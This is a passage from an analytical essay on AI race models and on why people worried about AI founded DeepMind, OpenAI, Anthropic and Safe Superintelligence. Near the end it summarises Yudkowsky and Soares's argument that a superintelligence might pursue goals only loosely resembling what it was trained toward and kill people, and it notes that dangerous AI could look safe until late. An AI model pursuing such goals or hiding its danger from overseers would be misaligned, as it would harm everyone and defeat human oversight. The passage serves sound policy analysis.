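With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams each choose 0.2, which gives an 80% chance. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win, and a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins. Halving the enmity e between two teams would make them completely safe. Doubling μ would have the same effect, because differences in capability would then decide more races and cutting corners would decide fewer.

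### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second-place team gets (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. To overtake the leader, it would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. That isn't worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

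In this model, a larger lead lets the leader be safer. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 1 lets it be completely safe. A leader with a rival right behind it gives up nearly all its precautions.

In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, x. It then chooses a safety level of x/(ne − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. The strongest team always wins, so the winner is very careless only when every team is weak. The table gives the chance of disaster in each version, calculated from the paper's formulas.

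| Teams, μ and e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot tell which races are close, so they cannot limit their risk-taking to those races. When μ is 2, two such teams are completely safe. If each learned the other's capability, the two would be within 1 of each other three times out of four, and in those cases the leader would cut its safety. But in the row with lower enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

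This warning about information depends heavily on the assumption that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

1/(1 + exp[−m(k₁ − k₂)]),

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning when m is 6 and a 99% chance when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. In less decisive races, states that discover they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra corner-cutting by states that discover they are close.

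### What a lead is worth, and what a newcomer adds

A developer that wants more safety might try to build a lead large enough to allow it. Under the rule s = Δ/e, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. Suppose everyone knows that two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety is 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. If a third team enters with a capability of 0.95 or 1.05, the lead shrinks to 0.05 and the chance of disaster rises to 95%. If it enters with 1.5, it leads by 0.5, chooses a safety of 0.5 and lowers the chance to 50%. A newcomer makes this race safer only if it leads by more than 0.1. This assumes that the other teams do not work faster once they see it coming.

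*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. With enough competitors, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda's explanation (UChicago Harris, 2026) is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

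Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public project can improve matters in some settings, partly because private firms respond by becoming more careful. Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams can also sometimes lower the chance of disaster when teams know only their own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0%, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

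A lead is less reassuring when the team behind has a real chance of catching up by cutting corners. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile to its rival, or has little capability, holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable laggard that badly wants to stop its rival will gamble while it is behind, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who were behind also tended to choose the unsafe option.

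### When one developer's care helps

*Racing to the Precipice* does not work out what happens if one team commits itself to complete safety, but the answer follows from its model. Without such a commitment, the two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 face a 50% chance of disaster. If one commits to a safety of 1 and the other believes it, the other can win without cutting safety as much, and its best choice is about 0.82. It then wins two races out of three, and the chance of disaster falls to 12%. The committed team wins less often than before, but its AI is always safe when it does win, so its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

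The rival has to see the commitment and believe it. If the rival stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls only to 44% and the careful team's expected payoff drops to 0.125.

Adding a third team also changes the result. Three teams would normally choose a safety of 0.33 each, for a 67% chance of disaster. If one commits to complete safety, the other two still race each other and choose about 0.48 each. The chance of disaster falls to 50%, and the careful team wins fewer than one race in 25. Its commitment lowers the risk by about as much as leaving the race would.

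Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment to go slower can make rivals slow down, sometimes to everyone's benefit. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about acting alone. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster gives them less time to learn how to make the AI safe, and a disaster at any lab ruins all of them. Gan measures danger as accumulated hazard, H. The chance of disaster is 1 − exp(−H), which is close to H when H is small.

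A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month would lower the accumulated hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate. π is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning that prize. In Gan's main example, Nr is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%. The rest is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, so the month has to lower the hazard by about 8.3%. A rule binding all three labs would require only a 0.25% reduction, because no lab could use the month to get ahead of another and the labs together would take the whole danger into account.

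The next table shows what follows from this difference in Gan's example.

| Who holds back | Research share of computing power | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% at each lab | 75% |
| One lab | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | 0.06% at each lab | 6% |
| All three, but for at most a year | 7.7% at each lab | 47% |

One careful lab reduces the chance of disaster by about a quarter as much as the common rule would, mostly by removing the danger it would have caused itself. The chance would have fallen to about 61% even if its rivals had not reacted, so their slowing down accounts for only about four more points. If the restraint is slight, rivals may even speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each lab would be worth without it.

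Gan took the 75% chance of disaster at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. If that chance is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. The common rule in the main example is also extreme, since it nearly halts capability research and stretches an 18-month period of rapid progress to 69 months.

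In Gan's model too, the chance of disaster rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two racing labs to 81% with four. The model keeps the total danger at any given speed the same however many labs there are, so this increase comes entirely from the labs' incentive to go faster.

### When safety research makes developers bolder

Better safety research should make a given system less dangerous. It may also lead developers to use systems they would otherwise have avoided, much as better brakes might tempt a driver to go faster.

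Stafford and colleagues model a race between two states. Each state's knowledge of a technology grows by chance from level 1 to level 3. At level 3, a state can use the technology without risk. Before then, it can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it reaches level 2, use a weaker and safer version. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e.

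In an example with low enmity (e = 0.3), one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster each time a state uses it. Solving their model with the numbers they chose gives the following totals for the whole race.

| Risk of the most powerful version at each use | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
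|---|---|---|
| Just below 17% | Both use it at once | 18% |
| Just above 17% | The laggard waits, and the leader uses the weaker version | 9% |
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |

Safety research that lowered the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% would thus make a disaster more than four times as likely. Even lowering it to 6% would leave a disaster more likely than if it had stayed at 21%. These figures assume that the states were cautious to begin with and that they settle on the safest equilibrium available to them. If both are already using the most powerful version, making it safer simply lowers the risk. Bitter rivals are more likely to be in that position, so safety research is more reliably useful between them than between mild rivals.

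In Gan's model, labs race faster when they all spend more on safety, but this cancels only part of the benefit. If every lab raises the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of disaster still falls from 75% to 54%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. In the model, such audits can lower the risk, but each lab gains as much as before from being early.

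Restricting what developers can spend may also backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but can lower the risk when there are few firms and raise it when there are many. A limit on computing power might therefore help in an industry with many firms but do harm in one with two or three, because each would have less to spend on safety.

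### When rivals can slow down together

In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analysed cooperation between AI developers without a formal model. Researchers have since tried to work out exactly when a mutual slowdown would last.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates when a race to build superintelligence changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game. The change happens when the chance that a finished system causes a catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

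That threshold matters only if each side can expect the other to hold off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) instead models a race in which each of two players expects the other to deploy anyway. The winner takes the whole prize, and a failed system ruins both. The size of the catastrophe then cancels out of each player's decision, just as it made no difference in the payoff table once a rival had cut its safety work. Tan concludes that the players would race even if they were certain to lose on average, and that smaller disasters along the way would not slow them.

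The term cancels only if the danger is the same whoever wins. If a careful developer is half as likely to cause a catastrophe as its rival, the danger depends on which one wins, and the term no longer cancels. The careful developer would then have good reason both to stay in the race and to remain careful. Tan's proposed remedies are to make developers liable for the harm they cause and to share the prize, which would make coming second more bearable.

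In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed of AI development at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while AI capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both firms' profits. Developing at top speed raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β.

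If both firms race instead of keeping to the pace of safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the rate of disaster is lower than this, racing is worth the risk to them and no lasting slowdown is possible. When the rate is higher than (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept going. Between these two values, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

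In an invented example, safety research moves at half of top speed, and a year of racing raises a firm's profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. The firms will race if the danger of going beyond safety research is below 5% a year. If it is between 5% and 10%, they can pace but might race. Above 10%, constant racing can't be sustained. Faster safety research lowers both thresholds, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

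Companies also use new models internally before anyone outside knows about them, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the same example, with a discount rate of 12% and a danger of 5.5% a year, the firms keep pacing only if they discover each other's progress within about 17 months. If the danger is 5.1%, they must discover it within about three months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with embedded evaluators, outside experts who follow a company's work from within.

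This is compatible with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two papers model different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are, make one decision and cannot react afterwards. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms see whether a rival is keeping to the agreed pace and can punish it by speeding up. Publishing how close a race is could therefore do harm, while letting inspectors check that firms have slowed down could do good. In practice, an inspector checking a firm's pace would probably also learn how capable the firm is.

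Much of the danger remains even if rivals can inspect each other perfectly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop permanently, each seeing immediately when the other has stopped. A firm stops when the extra profit from continuing no longer justifies the extra risk. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of disaster before both stop is 22% if market shares don't depend on who is ahead, and 78% if the leader gets a moderately larger share.

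When firms take time to notice that a rival has stopped, each would like the other to stop first. If each firm thinks the other will probably never stop, both race until a disaster happens. With a moderate level of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because it encourages each firm to wait for proof instead of stopping immediately. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

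### Where the assumptions are weakest

In most of these models, a single winner takes a large prize. AI companies have so far shared the market, and customers can switch to a rival's model when a better one appears. Winning is therefore less decisive, which should make the race safer. But when several companies run powerful systems at once, the losers' safety matters as well as the winner's. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's. If enmity is 1 and neither state knows its capability, each chooses only half as much safety as it would if only the winner's mattered, because its own effort now provides less protection.

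The assumption of a single finish line is also doubtful. A team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses its level of safety once and then finds out whether its AI works. Real developers release a model, watch what goes wrong and change the next one, so they can become more careful as the danger grows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is more realistic on this point because it has no finish line, but it assumes everyone can see exactly how far safety research has got. No such measure exists for AI, so two firms that sincerely promised to stay within the limits of safety research could still disagree about whether one of them had gone beyond those limits.

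The models' most important assumption may be that safety always slows a team down. Suppose each unit of safety lowers a team's score by c, the safety tax, instead of by 1. The equilibrium with no information becomes s = μ/(cne). For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, halving c from 1 to 0.5 would raise safety from 0.5 to 1, the same effect as halving their enmity. If customers preferred safer products strongly enough, c would be zero or negative and competition would push every team towards complete safety. Some safety work, such as making an AI system follow instructions reliably, probably helps to sell it. The models are a much better fit for decisions like holding a finished system back for six more months of testing, which probably doesn't help sales.

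## Why people worried about AI founded AI companies

In most race models, each additional developer makes a disaster more likely. Yet people who feared such a race founded several of the leading AI companies. The companies' founding documents, and emails that came out later, show how the founders went from worrying about AI to building it. These documents are good evidence of what the founders said they wanted, but not of whether their companies made AI safer.

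### DeepMind's terms with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Legg already thought the technology might be deadly. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called it his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

DeepMind needed far more computing power than a start-up without products could afford, and in January 2014 its founders sold it to Google for a reported £400 million. They negotiated safety terms that required Google to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology and barred it from using DeepMind's work for military purposes.

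Google never published the names of the board's members. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group. The founders had been able to set terms before the sale, but they had much less bargaining power afterwards.

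### OpenAI and its need for billions

The sale alarmed others who worried about AI because it left one company well ahead. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then a start-up investor, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI.

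In December 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a non-profit research company with no need to generate a financial return (OpenAI, 2015). Its donors had committed $1 billion, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. OpenAI thought human-level AI might come suddenly, and it wanted there to be a leading research institution by then that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

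OpenAI set out a fuller strategy in its 2018 Charter. It argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI itself because advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough. It also feared that the final stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

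Such a promise could make a race safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity between teams leads them to cut their safety work, and a team that intends to join the winner has less reason to hate losing. But the clause left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was well-intentioned, careful and close to success, when OpenAI would have the most to lose by admitting it. The clause also did not apply to careless rivals.

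OpenAI changed its structure within a year because it needed more money. In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board that February, wrote to his former colleagues that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately to matter next to Google. The following March, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to spend billions on computing and staff, and created a "capped-profit" company that could take investment. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

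The non-profit's board kept control of the new company. Directors who held a financial stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, and investors had to sign a statement that the Charter came first even if they lost money. OpenAI repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing. It also hoped to delay commercial products until it had created safe AGI, but by the next year it was selling access to GPT-3, its largest language model.

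In 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, the main aim was to attract more private investment, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with 26% of the company. Microsoft held 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors, so the article overstates the change when it equates the 26% stake with the foundation giving up nearly three-quarters of its control. But the foundation did give up its claim to all returns above the cap. In 2019 OpenAI had expected this surplus to be orders of magnitude larger than the investors' share if it succeeded.

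The wording of OpenAI's mission changed too. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that the 2024 version had been cut to one sentence about benefiting all of humanity, without mentioning safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the removal of "safely" with the restructuring. The 2015 announcement also exists in two versions. The copy in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, published the same day, says that AI should spread as broadly "as is possible safely", while the one now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". Changes of wording are weak evidence about conduct, and the Charter, which includes promises about safety, was still on the website in June 2026.

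The removal of OpenAI's promise to step aside is harder to dismiss as a change in wording. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the Charter with a new statement of principles from April 2026 and found that the new statement doesn't mention the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, instead expects that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI would then slow down together with the other projects and stay in the race, whereas under the Charter it would have left.

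### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Several of Anthropic's founders had helped to make AI research so expensive. According to Anthropic, they developed "scaling laws" at OpenAI in 2019, which showed that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, and then led the training of GPT-3. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Karen Hao (2026), in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, traces Amodei's departure to a deep dispute with Altman over the safety of superintelligent AI. SmarterX's *The Personal Feud Driving the AI Industry's Future* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that personal grudges and power struggles mattered just as much. Both accounts can be true, and founding documents naturally mention only the concern about safety.

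Anthropic began cautiously. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also generally kept its methods for making models more capable private, to avoid speeding up the field. Some early investors seem to have thought Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier forward. By 2026, Anthropic had some of the most capable models in the world.

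Anthropic also needed more money than sympathetic donors could supply. Amazon and Google began investing billions in it in 2023. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He wrote that this would probably enrich dictators, but that without Gulf capital it would be much harder to stay at the frontier, from which Anthropic planned to influence AI.

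Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, tried to avoid this kind of pressure altogether. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures. Because the company would sell nothing until it had built one, it would have no customers to lose while it worked on safety.

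The company was the most deliberate attempt to keep commercial pressure out. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything, so its protection from the market depended on investors' patience. In July Gross left for Meta, which had tried to buy the company. Later that year Sutskever was reconsidering the plan, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually. His reason had more to do with public understanding than with money, since people who have not seen a powerful system find it hard to imagine what one would mean.

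### The argument for taking part

The argument starts from Altman's premise that powerful AI is coming anyway. If so, a worried researcher who stays out can't stop it and affects only who builds it and how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei describes his company as a middle way. Building too fast is reckless, he argues, but not building at all would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers.

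Another argument, which Anthropic calls a major reason for its existence, is that safety researchers need frontier models. Some dangers may appear only when systems approach human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. For example, one method has two AI systems debate each other so that a person can judge which is right, and testing it with models that argue badly would reveal little about whether it works. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, only experiments on them could provide convincing evidence of it.

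That explains why researchers need access to frontier models, but not why they should start a company to build them. Anthropic answered that studying a model's inner workings or changing how it learns requires full access, which researchers don't get when they use someone else's model over the internet. In 2023 few outsiders had such access. Today they can download quite capable models to examine and modify, which weakens this part of the argument, although the strongest models still can't be downloaded. Anthropic also wanted an organisation that could put new safety research into products quickly, which would be hard for a research institute.

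The last part of the argument is that a company at the frontier has influence. It can try out safety practices that others may copy, tell governments what is coming, and be believed when it warns of danger. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that trying to reach the frontier could speed up dangerous technology in the name of safety. It said it had to avoid this, but it also thought that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. It called this a balancing act and offered no rule for how much acceleration would be too much.

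### The race to the top

Amodei calls this kind of influence the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says that it means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using competition to spread them, not hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to avoid losing talented staff. Anthropic's analyses of risk can also help the public oversee the industry.

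He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, X. When candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

Recruits who prefer careful companies reduce the safety tax in the race models. A practice that uses 2% of a company's computing power may not put it at a disadvantage overall if it also attracts better engineers. Candidates can reward only the practices they know about, however. They can see whether a company publishes its safety research, but they will struggle to find out how closely it monitors a model that only its staff use. Their influence also depends on how much a practice would set the company back.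 A rival might start publishing its research to keep a few engineers, but it probably wouldn't delay a finished model by six months to keep them.

Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects it produces some false signals, since a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise X whether or not X mattered to them. Amodei does not name any of the practices or companies, so outsiders can't check how often it has worked. There is at least one public example of a rival following Anthropic's lead. When Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would match it (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

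Amodei admits a "real tension" in the plan, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite many mistakes, and says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

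Mowshowitz responds to that footnote by arguing that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety. If it could achieve much of the improvement in safety from second place, he finds it hard to see why it should lead the race towards superintelligence. He also considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so even rivals that matched them would not be safe enough. The disagreement is about how much extra influence a company gains by leading and how much its leading speeds everyone up, and Amodei estimates neither.

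### "If I don't do it, someone worse will"

Some founders of AI companies have justified starting them by saying that someone worse would otherwise do the job. Philosophers were discussing this excuse decades earlier. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist in poor health with small children, who cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to an unscrupulous man who will pursue the research with more zeal.

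A utilitarian, who judges actions by their results, would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams objected that this makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. It also requires him to treat one of his deepest commitments as just another preference, which he can drop whenever doing so would produce better results. Williams called this an attack on a person's integrity.

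Williams did not think that integrity should always come first. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one of them himself, and Williams thought that he probably should. Someone who believes that joining an AI company would noticeably lower the risk of human extinction may see themselves in Jim's position. The cases differ because Jim knows exactly what will happen if he refuses, while nobody deciding whether to start an AI company has that certainty.

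George's case differs from the founders' in two ways. He would help by working slowly, while the founder of a frontier company has to do the dangerous work well enough to keep up with the leaders. By taking the job, George would also keep the more zealous man out of it, whereas a new AI company does not displace an existing one. OpenAI did not replace DeepMind, and Anthropic did not replace OpenAI. The excuse therefore fits a researcher who accepts an existing post better than it fits someone who founds a laboratory.

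Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to the excuse. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he too discussed a scientist offered work on chemical and biological weapons. Glover judged actions largely by their consequences, so he accepted that if someone else would otherwise do exactly the same harm, this counts in the scientist's favour. But he thought people were too quick to conclude that their contribution made no difference.

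Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who descend on a village and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, yet all the lunches are gone. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total, even if nobody could detect that share. Similarly, six AI companies that each speed up the field by two months can all call their own contribution negligible, although together they bring dangerous systems a year closer.

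Glover also warned that people who excuse taking a job by saying someone else would do it anyway overlook side effects. For example, a respected scientist who takes the job may make it easier for others to do the same. The AI companies' case also relies on side effects, but beneficial ones, because a careful company is supposed to improve its rivals. On Glover's view, whether a careful company should exist therefore depends on what its rivals would have done without it.

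### Whether each new company speeds up the race

An example with invented numbers shows what a careful newcomer would have to achieve. Suppose the existing companies have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A newcomer whose AI would carry a 10% risk joins the race, with a one in ten chance of winning. As in most race models, only the winner can cause a catastrophe.

If the rivals don't change their behavior, the overall risk falls to 19%. But if the extra competition makes them hurry and the risk from their AI rises above about 21.1%, the newcomer has made the world more dangerous despite being twice as safe as the others. If it shames or inspires them into reducing their risk to 15%, the overall risk drops to 14.5%. A small company therefore affects the overall risk mostly by changing how its rivals behave. If the company had an even chance of winning, the rivals' risk could rise to 30%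 before its entry did more harm than good.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, citing four unnamed people, reports that in late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told his staff to speed up a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. If this is right, Anthropic helped start the chatbot boom before releasing its own chatbot. But OpenAI must already have had most of the technology ready to move so fast, so Anthropic may have brought the release forward by only weeks or months.

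Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, also blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. The companies' history supports this up to a point. Fear of Google's lead helped create OpenAI, and distrust within OpenAI helped create Anthropic. Founders who say that powerful AI is coming anyway are part of the reason it is coming.

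None of this shows how fast AI would have advanced without these companies. Google had invented much of the underlying technology and had strong commercial reasons to develop it. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful or just faster. Any comparison between today's world and one without Anthropic has to include what its staff would have done instead.

### Founders' incentives

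A founder who concludes that the world needs a careful AI company also stands to become rich, famous and powerful if other people agree. The designer and researcher Andy Matuschak made this complaint soon after Anthropic published its views in 2023. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the document, he found no discussion of what the company's founders, funders and employees stood to gain. He expected all of them to face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and thought that a company claiming it would resist those incentives owed its readers a long explanation.

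His notes also quote Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, who thought Anthropic's plan depended almost entirely on trust in its leaders. Habryka found it hard to judge their character any better than he could have judged the character of FTX's leaders. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had invested heavily in Anthropic before his fraud came to light. Without trust in Anthropic's leaders, Habryka wrote, the company was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

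By April 2026 Anthropic's valuation had grown to $800 billion, according to Desmarais. That June, Amodei called on the industry to pause, days after Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, as the German broadcaster DW noted. Cynics can read the call as advertising for a powerful product, but it could also be sincere, since a real pause would probably reduce the company's value. The timing alone doesn't show which is true.

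The incentives do not explain everything. Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, long before he had a company to defend, and Legg gave his warning before DeepMind was sold. Bias is more likely later, when a founder has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release or whether building a more capable one is still justified. These are close calls, and money and pride can sway them without anyone lying.

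Legal structures are supposed to protect those decisions. Anthropic set up a trust that has no financial interest in the company and helps choose its board. A reader commenting on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that a large enough majority of shareholders might still be able to change the trust's terms and then replace the board. OpenAI's cap on investor returns lasted six years, which is a reason not to rely too much on any structure that owners can renegotiate.

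### Whether anyone should build it yet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the idea of a careful company at the frontier. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training but can't choose what the systems end up wanting. Evolution shaped people to like high-calorie food, yet people invented calorie-free sweeteners. In the same way, they argue, a superintelligence might want things that only loosely resemble what its developers rewarded, and people would die as it pursued them.

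Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers would have only one chance, because safety methods tested on weaker systems would have to work on the first system strong enough to kill everyone. They therefore want an international treaty that puts large collections of AI chips under supervision and stops the development of more powerful systems everywhere. If they are right, it does not matter much who wins the race, because a careful company's superintelligence would kill people too.

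In 2023 Anthropic had already acknowledged that making very advanced AI safe might be impossible. Amodei says he believes safe AI is possible and that his company would stop if it came to think otherwise. The dispute is partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about whether anyone would find out in time. Anthropic conceded that even in the most dangerous case, AI could look safe until very powerful systems exist, so a company waiting for clear evidence might get it too late.

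Some people who want a ban are less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the statement, according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

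Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy investigating risks from AI. He agrees with much of the case against AI companies, but joined Anthropic to help decide what character and values Claude should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future at more than 10%. He thinks that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify building superintelligence now. The only good justification he sees is that someone else may build it otherwise.

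He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. It can study dangerous behaviour in frontier models and publish the results, set an example to the industry, support regulation, and raise the alarm at the right moment. Global limits on AI would help mainly by giving people time to learn how to make it safe, so somebody has to do that work. But he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

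Even if Anthropic did more harm than good, Carlsmith would not consider that a decisive reason not to work there. A new employee normally strengthens whatever the institution is doing, so someone who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm. But a person whose own work counteracts the harm may still do good there. Carlsmith's situation is close to that of Williams's George, because the company exists whether or not he joins it. He leaves open Williams's question of whether such a job could be wrong even when its results are good, and relies on his intuition that some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to be there.

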